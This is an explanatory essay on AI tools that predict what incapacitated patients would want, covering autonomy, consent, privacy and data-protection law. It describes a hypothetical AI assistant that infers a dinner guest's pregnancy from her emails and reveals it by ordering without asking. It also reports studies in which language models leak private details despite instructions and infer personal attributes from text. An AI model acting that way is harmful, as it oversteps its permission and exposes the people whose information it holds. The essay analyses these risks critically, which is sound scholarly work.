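The retriever also depends on this kind of inference, because a person or a model has to decide which passages are relevant and which side they support. In Marchegiani's illustration, the retriever lists the patient's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and an email in which she calls her faith a big part of who she is as evidence for it. Neither record mentions life support. Many organ donors want every possible treatment, and religious people disagree about when to stop.

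Defenders could also make the prediction without fine-tuning. Software could retrieve the relevant passages, have a language model estimate from them what the patient would want, and show the family both the passages and the estimate. Marchegiani argues that the method used in the interview study wouldn't work here, partly because years of messages would have to fit into a single prompt. Retrieval would avoid that problem and keep dates and context. The prediction might still persuade the family more than it should, so it would make sense to show them the passages first.

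Marchegiani's objections to fine-tuning are strong, particularly those about lost dates and outdated views, but they are weaker against prediction in general. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates the quotations, others a prediction and others both, then checking which group best predicts the answers of patients who can still speak for themselves.

The second half of the dilemma also depends on what the prediction is for. A model that falls back on what similar people want may still be right more often than a relative who doesn't know what the patient would want. Marchegiani counts this fallback as a failure because the proposal was supposed to base decisions on the patient's own values. Her objection is therefore partly about whether an accurate prediction is enough to respect someone's autonomy.

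### Why no hospital uses one

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that no hospital had adopted any kind of preference predictor in the 18 years since researchers proposed the idea. They mainly blame the predictors' design, more than ethical objections or technical difficulties. Researchers have treated predictors as substitutes for advance directives, so the predictors produce a few general preferences and apply them everywhere.

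Intensive care usually involves a series of decisions. In the first hour, the stroke patient's doctors need to know whether to start a ventilator. A week later, when they know more about how disabled she is likely to be, they may need to know whether to continue it, and later whether to use a feeding tube. Her daughter's views, and how much her mother would have wanted them to count, may matter at every stage. A prediction that she "would refuse a ventilator" doesn't help much with most of these decisions. Using severe brain injury as their example, Ferrario and colleagues argue that developers should design predictors around the decisions a particular ward has to make.

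Their explanation is plausible, but the lack of a finished product must also be part of the reason. The Swiss models were a proof of concept for a single question. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they were still developing a detailed prototype of the personalised predictor and had not formally tested it. They were also studying how accurate it would have to be before patients and relatives were willing to use it.

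## Does acting on a correct prediction respect the person?

Suppose the software correctly predicts that the stroke patient would refuse the ventilator, and the doctors let her die. She would have chosen this outcome, but she didn't choose it, and some philosophers think this matters.

A pollster who could predict every vote in an election would still have no right to fill in the ballots, even though the winner would be the same. But voters can vote for themselves, whereas the stroke patient can't decide anything, so someone else will be deciding for her whether or not they follow the prediction.

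According to McFarland (2025), Annoni argues that predictors can't respect patients' autonomy because autonomy is more than getting what one prefers. In 2022, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defended the group-based predictor, which Wendler helped to design, against several objections of this kind. Earp and colleagues have since defended the personalised version.

### Does it matter why the doctors got it right?

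The philosopher Stephen John gives the example of Jane, an elderly and observant Catholic. If age and religion both help to predict what patients want, a group-based predictor will use both. Jane may see her religion as a reason to choose one treatment over another but think her age is irrelevant. Someone who is Catholic only in name and campaigns for retired people might think the opposite. John objects that a decision based partly on Jane's age doesn't respect her autonomy, because it relies on something she wouldn't accept as a reason.

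Jardas and colleagues reply that this confuses reasons with evidence. If people born in the American Midwest are less likely to want aggressive treatment at the end of life, a predictor can use a patient's birth in Ohio as evidence of what she wants without treating it as a reason to let her die.

John could answer that surrogates should avoid clues the patient would have objected to. Jardas and colleagues imagine a woman called Tilquin, unconscious after a car crash, who wasn't proud of where she was born and didn't want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. If her surrogate includes her birthplace, the prediction has a 75% chance of being right. Without it, the chance is 55%. They think that respect for her autonomy favours including it, because the treatment she receives is part of her life and her surrogate's reasoning isn't. In their view, her wish about the reasoning still counts,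 but as a separate consideration for him to weigh against her autonomy.

That line is hard to maintain. Suppose a woman dreads her estranged brother deciding whether she lives. If he decides as she would have, she gets the right treatment, but what she tried to prevent has still happened. Jardas and colleagues accept that some patients care more about how others decide than about what they decide, and that doctors should take this into account. So the disagreement is partly about what to call "autonomy".

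They also imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses which treatments you would want. You would presumably want your spouse to use any clue that helped, including ones you would never count as reasons for your choice. But the game pays only for correct answers, and the dispute is about whether correct answers are all that matters.

The personalised predictor seems to avoid John's objection, since it uses what the patient herself has said. Earp and colleagues add that it could give relatives reasons they could assess. It might cite an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. But when the records contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from other people, as Marchegiani argues, and John's objection applies in those cases.

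Earp and colleagues doubt that respecting a patient's wishes requires knowing the reasons for them. If a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect that without knowing why. This works as long as his situation matches the prediction. If his chance of recovery turned out to be 30%, or he could expect to recover his speech but not his memory, the family would need to know what he wanted to avoid.

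### Can facts about other people settle her case?

Nathaniel Sharadin uses a legal puzzle to object to group-based prediction. A blue bus kills a man, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. A civil court normally needs to find only that the company was more likely than not to blame, yet many legal scholars think the ownership figure alone shouldn't be enough. The company may have trained its drivers better than its rivals did, and the figure doesn't reflect that. Likewise, a prediction based on a patient's age and background doesn't reflect the thinking that may have led her to a view unusual for someone like her.

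Jardas and colleagues answer that a full predictor would use individual evidence wherever it exists. They also describe four ways for a hospital to use a prediction:

1. ask the surrogate whether they would like to see it;
2. show it to every surrogate;
3. follow it unless the family objects;
4. follow it even if the family objects.

Only the fourth shuts out what the family knows about the patient.

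They see another difference between the hospital and the court. A court presumes that the company isn't liable unless the evidence shows otherwise. They think there is no presumption either way when a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, and so no reason to exclude weak evidence.

This reply is less convincing for the stroke patient's first hour in hospital, because doctors do have a default then, which is to treat her, and they can't undo a death. It is more convincing a week later, when everyone knows more about her likely disability and neither option is clearly better.

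The bus case most resembles that of a patient who has no relatives or friends and has left no evidence of her wishes. Her doctors would have only statistics to guide them. Jardas and colleagues think a predictor would be most valuable and least objectionable for such a patient. They are probably right, since the doctors would otherwise have to rely on their own values or on a guess, and neither is more personal to her than statistics are.

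Sharadin also worries that a predictor treats people as if their age or education determined their choices. But predicting a choice doesn't stop the person from making it. If you know that a friend will turn down a cigarette, she still makes that choice herself.

### What counts as a correct prediction?

A woman with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that would save her life, even though she very much wants to live. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the personalised predictor should predict her refusal or her wish to live if she were unconscious. Earp and colleagues agree with him that it should aim for the patient's deeper values, so they would give her the drip.

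Most people would probably agree about the drip, but that answer changes the predictor's purpose. If she were awake and competent, doctors would have to accept her refusal even if it came from fear. A system that discounts her fear is predicting an idealised preference, so somebody has to decide which of her attitudes are only obstacles. That is fairly easy to decide for a phobia but much harder for a fear of dependence, which could be either an irrational dread or one of the most important things about her.

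Mainz (*The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, 2022) thinks that Jardas and colleagues answered the objections they considered but missed one about higher-order preferences. These are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A patient might want every possible treatment and also wish that she were less afraid of dying. A tool could then correctly predict what she wants but leave out her own view of that preference. Mainz considers this objection at least as powerful as the others, though perhaps not enough to reject predictors altogether.

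### A prediction isn't a decision

Funer and Hempeler point out that even when a prediction is correct, the patient hasn't exercised her authority over her own care. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) describe two ideas of autonomy that help explain why people disagree about how much this matters.

If autonomy is sovereignty, a person exercises it by weighing the options, making a decision and expressing it. An unconscious woman can't do any of this, even with help from her daughter or a software predictor, so sovereignty gives no reason to prefer the daughter's judgment to the predictor's output. If autonomy is authenticity, respecting it means making decisions that fit the patient's own preferences, and an accurate predictor could help a great deal with that.

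Sovereignty helps explain why a predicted refusal shouldn't bind doctors the way a real one does. Wilkinson and colleagues note that doctors who treated a competent patient against her will might be committing assault, even if the treatment was very beneficial. Her refusal is binding because she made it. The weight of a prediction depends entirely on the evidence for it, so doctors can set it aside if they learn, for example, that it rests on answers she gave when she misunderstood the odds of survival.

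### Who should decide?

Some philosophers believe that families have a right to decide for an unconscious relative even when they are bad at guessing what the relative would want. On this view, being cared for by people who love you matters more than getting the treatment you would have picked. Jardas and colleagues test this view with the case of a 30-year-old who is unconscious after a car accident but would live another fifty good years if treated briefly. No hospital should let the family refuse the treatment just because they prefer to.

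A more plausible version is that patients themselves want their families to decide. Many do, but mostly because they think their families know what they want. Jardas and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.8% gave priority to keeping the family involved even when the family doesn't know what the patient wants. In one survey, 7% didn't want their family involved at all, and in other surveys up to a quarter would rather leave the decision to their doctors.

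Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and people to make the final decision. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* gives a reason to doubt that it would stay optional in practice. It discusses a family who think their mother's treatment no longer helps her and that her condition is at odds with who she was. If software predicted that she would want to continue treatment, her doctors might feel bound by the prediction, because courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests.

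Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to explain themselves when they disagree with doctors. They also see a possible benefit, because a son who argues against the prediction may have to ask himself whether he is saying what his mother would want or is moved by his own grief, or even by his inheritance. That could improve some decisions, but it could also be cruel to him if the prediction is wrong.

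### Would she have agreed?

Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would have given if asked. Substituted judgment relies on something very similar, as does Rawls when he asks what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance. Ronald Dworkin replied to Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

Dworkin argues that if someone signs a contract that turns out badly for them, their signature is a strong reason to hold them to it. But suppose that on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100 if someone had asked, because you didn't know what it was worth, and on Tuesday you find out that it is valuable. It would be absurd for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have agreed on Monday. There may be other good reasons to make people do things, but the fact that they would have agreed adds nothing to those reasons.

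Yet the consent someone would have given seems to matter in some cases. Most people would think it worse to give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion if her religion would have led her to refuse it. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch tries to explain both reactions by separating sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own life, from nonalienation, which is living in a way that fits one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give anyone the final say, but it can show whether a treatment would conflict with the patient's deep commitments.

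In the painting case, the owner is awake and objects. Relying on Monday's imaginary consent would override his real refusal and so obviously attack his sovereignty. The stroke patient hasn't refused anything and can't. Withholding the ventilator because she would have refused it doesn't override any choice of hers, and it may spare her a life she would have found unbearable. Dworkin is still right that she hasn't agreed to anything. If she regains the ability to decide, doctors can't hold her to what the software predicted she would have wanted.

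Enoch's distinction also suggests that some correct predictions should count for more than others. Forcing a transfusion on someone who believes it is a grave sin would violate a commitment that shapes her whole life. If a patient would have mildly preferred one painkiller to another, ignoring that preference hardly alienates her from her commitments. The probability that a patient would refuse a treatment doesn't measure how much the refusal matters to her.

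The same reasoning gives less support to the dinner assistant. It might correctly predict that a guest would choose the risotto, but she is awake and has a phone, so it could ask her. Ordering without asking takes away a choice she could have made. That loss is trivial for a dinner order, but it wouldn't be if an assistant submitted her resignation from her job, even if she had been about to resign.

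### What silence means in organ donation

Presumed consent treats silence as agreement. It is cruder than hypothetical consent because nobody has to work out what a particular person would have said. Organ donation is the best-known example. Under an opt-out rule, people count as donors unless they have said no, whereas an opt-in rule requires them to have said yes.

Someone who hasn't opted out may be happy to donate, but may also never have heard of the rule, or may dislike thinking about death. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 would want to donate and 30 wouldn't. (These numbers are invented.) If half of those with a view that they need to register get round to it, the two rules work out like this:

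| Rule | Silent people | What silence counts as | Silent people it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 65 | No | 35 who would have donated |
| Opt-out | 85 | Yes | 15 who would have refused |

The opt-out rule makes fewer mistakes, but they are of a different kind. If taking organs from someone who would have refused is more than

35/15 ≈ 2.3

times as bad as missing a willing donor, the opt-in rule is better. Missing a donor can also cost the life of someone on the waiting list, so many people would put the ratio well below that. The result also depends on how easy it is to object. If 27 of the 30 unwilling people opted out, only three would be left for the rule to get wrong.

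In practice, opt-out rules are usually less strict than this. Since 2020, England has treated most adults who haven't recorded a decision as having agreed to donate their organs, but nurses still talk to the family, and doctors are very unlikely to go ahead if the family is firmly opposed. These conversations may produce better evidence of what the dead person wanted, although a family can also block a donation that the person would have wanted.

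It isn't clear that opt-out rules increase organ donation. Countries that have them often have more donors, but those countries may also have better organised transplant services. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing five countries, including Argentina, Sweden and Wales, before and after they switched to opt-out. They reported in 2024 that switching hadn't raised the rate of donation from people who had died.

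Automatic enrolment made a huge difference in retirement plans because an employee who does nothing is in the plan. But the organs of a donor who never stated a preference reach a patient only if the donor dies in circumstances that allow donation, the hospital acts quickly and the family doesn't object.

Donation rates also can't show whether a rule follows people's wishes. A rise could come from willing people who had never got round to registering or from unwilling people who had never got round to objecting. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people who haven't recorded a choice whether they want to donate, and compare their answers with the rule's default.

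A hospital that used a predictor on every patient who hadn't objected would be relying on presumed consent, as opt-out donation does. The hospital's case would be weaker, because there is no register of objections to predictors and hardly anyone knows they exist.

### Do people want a predictor?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 publications and found more arguments against predictors than for them. They knew of only three studies of what people think about these predictors.

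The largest study, a survey led by Wendler, asked 1,169 people to imagine that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions about their treatment. 78.9% wanted doctors to use a predictor and 15.2% didn't. Supporters thought it would make them more likely to get the treatment they wanted, or take some of the burden off their relatives.

This is less of an endorsement than it sounds. According to Jardas and colleagues, the question was whether people would want a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, which nobody has yet shown in a hospital. The supporters also wanted different things:

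- 54% of all respondents wanted their family to receive the prediction;
- 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected;
- 7% wanted doctors to follow it even then.

Most respondents wanted their families to have more information, and very few wanted software to overrule their families. The survey also asked about a predictor based on facts such as age and religion. Someone comfortable with that might not want software to read ten years of her messages.

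In a much smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. The other five thought that decisions should depend on what is best for the patient. The surrogates' concerns included hospitals using predictors to avoid paying for expensive treatment and the tools being biased against minorities. These concerns deserve serious attention because people who have made such decisions know things about hospitals that a survey respondent may not.

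Benzinger and colleagues sent questionnaires to 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany, and describe the doctors' attitudes as wide-ranging. Earp and colleagues read the same results as showing general hesitance. Many doctors worried that they wouldn't be able to explain a prediction or that patients would lose their individuality. They also thought that AI could be more objective and save time.

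### People who would object

If a hospital's patients shared the views in Wendler's survey, about 15% wouldn't want a predictor. The other patients' approval doesn't give doctors permission to use it on those who don't want it. Similarly, if 79% of patients with bad knees wanted an operation, a surgeon still couldn't operate on the rest.

A hospital can easily respect a recorded objection. Jardas and colleagues accept that a patient's opposition is a reason not to use a predictor, although they don't count it as a matter of autonomy. But most patients will have recorded nothing, so the hospital may not know whether the stroke patient would object. If it assumes that she would probably approve because most people do, it is using a statistic about other people to justify using statistics about other people, which may be exactly what she would have objected to.

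The hospital cannot avoid deciding whether to use the ventilator, but it can make that decision without a predictor, as hospitals do now. If she has a daughter who knew her well, the hospital loses little by leaving the predictor out. If she has nobody, it may lose a great deal, because the software could be the only source of evidence about her wishes.

An objector would have a weaker complaint if the hospital gave the daughter the prediction as one piece of evidence than if doctors automatically followed it. Even so, she can't forget the number once she has seen it. Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by asking patients about predictors during an earlier admission for something else, while they can still answer.

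### Using predictions to judge what is best for her

Even if predictions couldn't respect a patient's autonomy, they might help doctors judge what is good for her. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictions could make best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care, faster, more consistent and more accurate. They think this would be true even if the objection to impersonal evidence were much stronger than it plausibly is.

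Impersonal evidence causes less trouble here. Doctors already use figures about other patients to estimate whether the stroke patient will survive, and nobody thinks this insults her. They could also weigh a prediction that she would hate living with a severe disability alongside her prognosis and the pain that treatment would cause, without having to treat it as a substitute for her decision.

The proposal risks changing only how doctors describe their decisions. If they always did what the software predicted and called it the patient's best interests, John and Sharadin could raise the same objections. The proposal makes a difference only if other evidence can outweigh the prediction.

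A correct prediction of what someone would choose may also be poor evidence of what is good for her. The stroke patient might refuse the ventilator because she doesn't want her daughter to give up work to look after her. Doctors using substituted judgment would follow that generous choice, but it doesn't show that dying would be better for her.

### Children

A newborn has no views about being on a ventilator, and a twelve-year-old's views may change. Software could estimate what the child will want as an adult. Wilkinson and colleagues call this a paediatric version of the personalised predictor and argue that it can't work the way substituted judgment does for adults.

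An adult who loses capacity once had a stake in what would happen to her, and could reasonably expect others to respect her wishes. A child's adult self doesn't exist yet, so it is hard to see how she could have the authority to overrule the child, especially when the decision may determine whether she ever exists. If the girl who refuses a heart transplant dies at thirteen, she will never become an adult who could approve or regret the refusal.

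"What will she want?" can also mean what the adult would choose if she could travel back and decide for herself, or whether she will later be glad about what other people chose. The answers can differ because the treatment may change her. Wilkinson and colleagues call a preference self-reinforcing if either decision makes the person more likely to approve of that decision later. Suppose that 80% of children who have a certain operation are later glad they had it, and 80% of those who don't are later glad they didn't. Software could correctly predict that a child would approve of the operation if she had it, and of not having it if she didn't. People can also come to regret whichever decision was made.

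Somebody also has to decide which future preferences count. A person may see the same operation differently at 18, 40 and 80. The best guide might be the views she holds for longest or the views she holds when she looks back over her whole life, and accurate predictions can't settle which to use. Researchers would also have to wait years to find out whether their predictions were right.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore think that predictions should mainly inform judgments about a child's best interests. Predictions would be most useful for children who can't yet make the decision but will be able to later. For children who will never have that capacity, they think using predictions is probably inappropriate, because these children will never become adults with capacity whose views the software could predict.

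Even where predictions are useful, accuracy that would be impressive for adults might not be enough for children. A tool that is right 80% of the time would guess most adults' wishes better than their relatives do. But parents and doctors normally decide for children by judging what is good for them, not by guessing what they will want as adults. The tool would have to improve on that judgment, and it is unclear how anyone would test whether it did.

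Older children who understand the decision are a harder case. If adults have a right to make choices they will regret, and a sixteen-year-old understands her situation as well as an adult would, a prediction of regret doesn't justify overruling her. Some courts have still overruled such refusals when the child's life was at stake, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider that defensible. It would be less controversial to tell her what the software predicts and discuss it with her. She may not believe the prediction, since few teenagers expect to change their minds, but she could at least argue with it.

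## May an AI read a person's records to find out what they would want?

Software would have to search the stroke patient's messages to predict from her own words what she would want, and she never agreed to that search. The usual question in such cases is whether the patient consented to the use of "her data", which combines three separate permissions: to hold the data, to draw an inference from it, and to act on the inference.

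Suppose that one of the dinner guests, in emails to the host over several weeks, turns down a wine tasting and asks whether a restaurant serves anything besides raw fish. The host's AI assistant reads the emails, concludes that she is pregnant, and orders her an alcohol-free cocktail and a starter without soft cheese. Everyone at the table notices. She didn't mind the host keeping her emails, but she never agreed to let software work out from them that she was pregnant, let alone order a meal that revealed it. It doesn't help that the conclusion was right. The assistant could have protected her just as well by asking all seven guests what they avoid.

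Many people would allow a prediction of what they would want but limit how others use it. Most people in Wendler's survey wanted their family to see a prediction, but few wanted it to override the family's decision. A patient could also let doctors use a prediction as a reason to keep her on a ventilator, but never as a reason to take her off one.

Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. A hospital can delete a file, and an auditor can check whether doctors followed a prediction. It is much harder to stop someone who has read a message from drawing conclusions from it.

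### Permission given in advance

The bioethicist Berger asks whether the wish to serve a patient justifies searching "the depths of the patient's digital self". Earp and colleagues answer that the patient would ideally have given permission while she still could, since a right to privacy includes a right to share. She might release her medical file and the messages she sent her sister, but not her search history. Many phones already let owners do this on a small scale, by filling in a medical card that paramedics can open without the passcode. The owner chooses what is on the card and has a good idea who will read it.

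Nobody can foresee what later software will infer from a person's records. Someone who agrees today may picture a program that searches for the word "ventilator". Earp and colleagues note that current models can also learn from video and sound, so a permission to use "my records" might one day let software analyze the tremor in her voice. She could limit her permission to one question for a few years, but then she would have to keep renewing it.

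Advance permission costs little accuracy for the people who give it. The loss comes from everyone else. Say that a predictor is right 75% of the time with private records and 65% without them, and that a third of patients give permission, which is roughly the share of American adults who have completed an advance directive. (The accuracy figures are invented.) Overall accuracy is then

1/3 × 75% + 2/3 × 65% ≈ 68%,

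so two-thirds of the possible gain disappears. The people who give permission are also likely to be those who have written down their wishes anyway, and a prediction adds least for them.

### Permission from a relative

The daughter's authority to decide whether her mother goes on a ventilator may not extend to permitting a search of her mother's messages, even if the search would help her decide. She has authority over treatment because somebody must make that decision, but nobody has to read the messages. Her mother may also have kept things from her in particular, such as a debt or a love affair. Earp and colleagues would require relatives to follow the law on consenting for someone else, and would respect a patient's known objection to the use of her social media.

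A relative who controls the records can also distort the prediction. A son who believes that his mother would want every possible treatment could release the emails she wrote to her priest and hold back the ones she wrote to her oldest friend. Even an honest relative may leave out whatever is embarrassing. A hospital could insist on all the records or none, which would stop relatives from choosing which ones to share but expose more of her life. Or the software could read everything and show the family only its conclusion. That would keep her secrets from them, but they couldn't check whether the conclusion was sensible.

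### Public posts only

Software could instead use only what the patient published. She chose to let strangers read her posts, so using them doesn't break a confidence, and no relative has to open her inbox. The objection is that she published them for a different purpose. Someone who jokes online about preferring death to a nursing home hasn't agreed to let a hospital treat the joke as evidence of her wishes.

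Earp and colleagues accept that this approach may be less accurate, though nobody has measured by how much. They point to research in which people who felt more able to express their "true self" online posted more often and more personally, so software might be able to tell whose posts deserve more weight. That wouldn't help with sincere mistakes. The editorial in Bioethics Today gives the example of someone who repeatedly posts that they would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal injury. Many people who have such an injury find life better than they had expected, and a predictor that relied on the posts would repeat the person's mistake.

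### Reading records in an emergency

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent when the decision is urgent. The same grounds clearly justify some searches of her records, such as checking for an allergy, because few patients would want a doctor to wait for permission to do that.

But emergency treatment usually keeps her options open, while a search of her private messages can't be undone. It is also unlikely to change what the doctors do in the first hour. In the earlier example, 30% of patients like her would want the ventilator, and when her daughter was on the way with written instructions, the doctors should have started it unless the chance was below about 4%. To bring the odds down that far, the messages would have to be stronger evidence of refusal than of acceptance by a factor of

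(0.3 / 0.7) ÷ (0.2 / 5) ≈ 11.

People who would refuse would have to be about eleven times as likely to write such messages as people who wouldn't. A signed refusal could easily be evidence that strong, but a few complaints about relying on other people probably aren't.

This suggests that in an emergency an AI may search a person's records only for allergies, advance directives, religious refusals of blood and a relative's phone number. Such a narrow search will miss indirect evidence, which matters most when every option is irreversible, as when a bleeding patient may belong to a religion that forbids transfusions. A wider search is much easier to justify in such cases, provided that somebody can do it in time.

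### Patients with nobody to ask

Patients with no relative or friend to speak for them may gain most from a predictor. Earp and colleagues think a personalised one could be a major improvement for them even if it were no more accurate than a typical surrogate.

Patients with no one to speak for them are also the easiest to wrong. Nobody can refuse a search of their records on their behalf, notice that an email was sarcastic, or complain if the hospital keeps the results. Requiring a relative's permission would leave these patients without a prediction of what they would want, but without that requirement, software would read their private messages when nobody could object for them.

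In England and Wales, a hospital must bring in an independent advocate before giving serious, non-urgent treatment to someone who lacks capacity and has no family or friends to consult. That advocate could also decide which records the software may use and question its prediction. But an advocate who never met the patient can't correct a prediction as a daughter could, so predictions would still be somewhat less accurate. Isolated patients may also have written few messages to search.

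### Information used in the wrong setting

People share things with some people that they hide from others, so information is not simply private or public. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy called contextual integrity on this idea. To judge whether a use of information is appropriate, she looks at who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender passes it on. In her theory, sharing violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from.

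Suppose the stroke patient messaged a friend, in confidence, that she had started drinking heavily after her husband died. If hospital software reads that message, the same information goes to a different recipient on different terms. An intensive-care doctor might use it to treat her better, but a committee deciding who gets a transplant might count it against her, as the models in the kidney experiments consistently did with heavy drinkers.

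Nissenbaum thinks a new use of records that breaks established norms needs a defence, but it may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. A hospital exists partly to treat people as they would wish, so it could defend a search that serves only that purpose. Keeping the results for its billing department would be much harder to defend.

AI assistants face this problem constantly, because they hold information from every part of a user's life and write to people in all of them. In a 2024 study called PrivacyLens, Yijia Shao and colleagues built tasks from 493 situations in which sharing certain information would break an ordinary expectation of privacy. In each task, a model had access to material such as emails and notes and had to write a message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when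 instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so being able to identify the norm wasn't enough to make them follow it.

In 2025, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models with long-term memory. They invented users with more than 100 personal details each, then set tasks for which some details were necessary and others were inappropriate to share. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details where it shouldn't have. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% after one task, but the figure rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. So an error rate that looks negligible for one email can matter a lot to someone who uses an assistant every day.

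The study's users were imaginary, people may disagree about which details belong in which message, and newer models may leak less. Among the models tested, those that leaked less also tended to be less useful, often because they left out details the task required. For example, an assistant could keep the guest's pregnancy secret by never mentioning anyone's diet, but then it couldn't order a dinner that suits the guests' diets.

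### Inferences that reveal secrets

Someone who avoids disclosing a fact may still reveal it through other things they write. Refolo and colleagues cite evidence that software can predict people's personalities from their Facebook likes better than their spouses can. The 2015 study compared the predictions with how people described themselves in a questionnaire, and the software needed about 300 likes to outperform a spouse.

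Language models can do something similar with ordinary prose. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and had them infer eight facts, including age, sex, income and location. The best model, GPT-4, was right 85% of the time with its first guess and 95% with its first three. In one example, a user complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. A commercial anonymising tool that removed obvious clues lowered the score for location, but the model was still right more than half the time.

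The researchers couldn't ask the users for the truth, so they relied on what careful human readers had worked out from the same accounts. The experiment therefore shows that a model can match a patient human investigator, at what the researchers estimate is about a hundredth of the cost. The lower cost itself reduces privacy, because software can go through everybody's old comments, including those of the many people who wouldn't interest anyone enough to spend an afternoon reading them.

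Wrong inferences can do harm too. Suppose that 2% of dinner guests are pregnant, and that software identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 1,000 guests, it would flag 18 who are pregnant and 49 who aren't, so nearly three-quarters of the guests whose drinks it changed would not be pregnant.

### The people who wrote to her

Other people wrote roughly half of the stroke patient's messages. A friend may have written to her about an abortion, and a colleague about his depression. Neither agreed to let a hospital read these messages, and the patient could not have consented for them on her own form.

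Software could read only the messages the patient wrote, but these often make no sense alone. If a friend wrote "I'd rather die than end up like my mother" and the patient replied "God, me too", the reply is strong evidence only to someone who can read the friend's message. The patient's own messages also contain plenty about other people. A reasonable compromise might let the software read whole conversations but keep other people's words out of anything it shows to relatives or doctors. This would reduce the intrusion on other people's privacy but not end it, and it would make the evidence harder to check.

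Defenders could say that few people would blame the daughter if she scrolled through the same conversations to look for her mother's wishes. But she would probably stop once she found what she needed, and she wouldn't produce a searchable copy.

### From serving someone to steering them

A profile that shows what a patient fears could help her doctors respect her wishes, but it would also show a salesman how to frighten her. Similarly, an assistant that has learned when its user gives in to an upgrade could use that knowledge to serve the user or to sell to them. Bioethics Today notes that social media algorithms already shape people's preferences, partly by changing what they see. A predictor that learns from someone's clicks may therefore be learning preferences that such algorithms helped create.

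The evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive is mixed. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and education, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over humans. But a study with about 77,000 participants, led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that personalising arguments made only a small difference compared with how developers had trained and prompted the model. Both experiments used little information about each person compared with ten years of messages, so neither shows how persuasive an AI with a full profile could be.

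Steering a user's choices is hard to distinguish from predicting them. If an assistant regularly offers a user what its maker would like her to want, she will often accept, and her acceptance will count as evidence that the prediction was right.

### What a local model would solve

Earp and colleagues point out that a hospital could run an openly available model on its own computers, so a predictor doesn't have to send anyone's data to a technology company. This is a good answer to the fear that a developer will keep the messages, train other products on them or use them to sell advertising. It also removes one party with an interest in steering the patient.

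Running the model on the hospital's own server doesn't change who is reading what. If a patient wrote about their drinking in a message meant only for a friend, the hospital is still taking that message out of context. A local model can infer a secret as easily as a remote one, and if the records mention a friend's abortion, either model will have access to it. The hospital may also have its own reasons to steer the decision about the patient's care, such as a shortage of beds. If it fine-tunes a model on the patient's records, it must protect that model too, since the model may reproduce parts of them.

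Running the model on the patient's own phone would keep more of their information from the hospital, but somebody would still have to unlock the phone and ask the question. A model small enough for a phone would also probably predict less accurately.

### European law on sensitive records

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats storing data and analysing it as separate uses that each need a lawful basis. A company that collected messages to deliver them can't reuse them for any purpose it likes.

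The GDPR goes further for some kinds of data. Article 9 prohibits using data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions, sex life or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Several exceptions resemble the sources of permission above. A person can give explicit consent or "manifestly" make the data public. Health professionals bound by secrecy can use data to provide care. And if someone can't consent, others may use the data when this is necessary to protect a vital interest, meaning roughly their life.

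That last exception covers a search for allergies. It fits less well when doctors are looking for evidence that would lead them to let the patient die, so a hospital would probably have to rely on the exception for health care. That exception covers her medical file, but it is doubtful that it also covers ten years of private messages.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests. Officials would have published parts of the declaration online, including his partner's name. Although the name isn't sensitive in itself, the court held that publishing it counted as using sensitive data because it could reveal his sexual orientation. In 2024, the court decided that the details people enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy are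 health data, even if the medicines don't need a prescription.

By this reasoning, a guest's request for a meal without pork may be sensitive data, because it can reveal a religion. The host is exempt, since the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, but the company that runs his assistant isn't. Some lawyers worry that the rule will cover almost all data once software is good enough at inferring sensitive facts from it. Ten years of messages would be covered in any case, because the court held in a 2023 ruling against Meta that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings all of it under Article 9.

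The exception for public data is narrower than it sounds. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned at a public event that he is gay. In 2024, the court held that this didn't entitle Facebook to target advertising at him using other data about his sexual orientation gathered elsewhere. So when a patient posts about her illness, the exception doesn't automatically cover other records of it.

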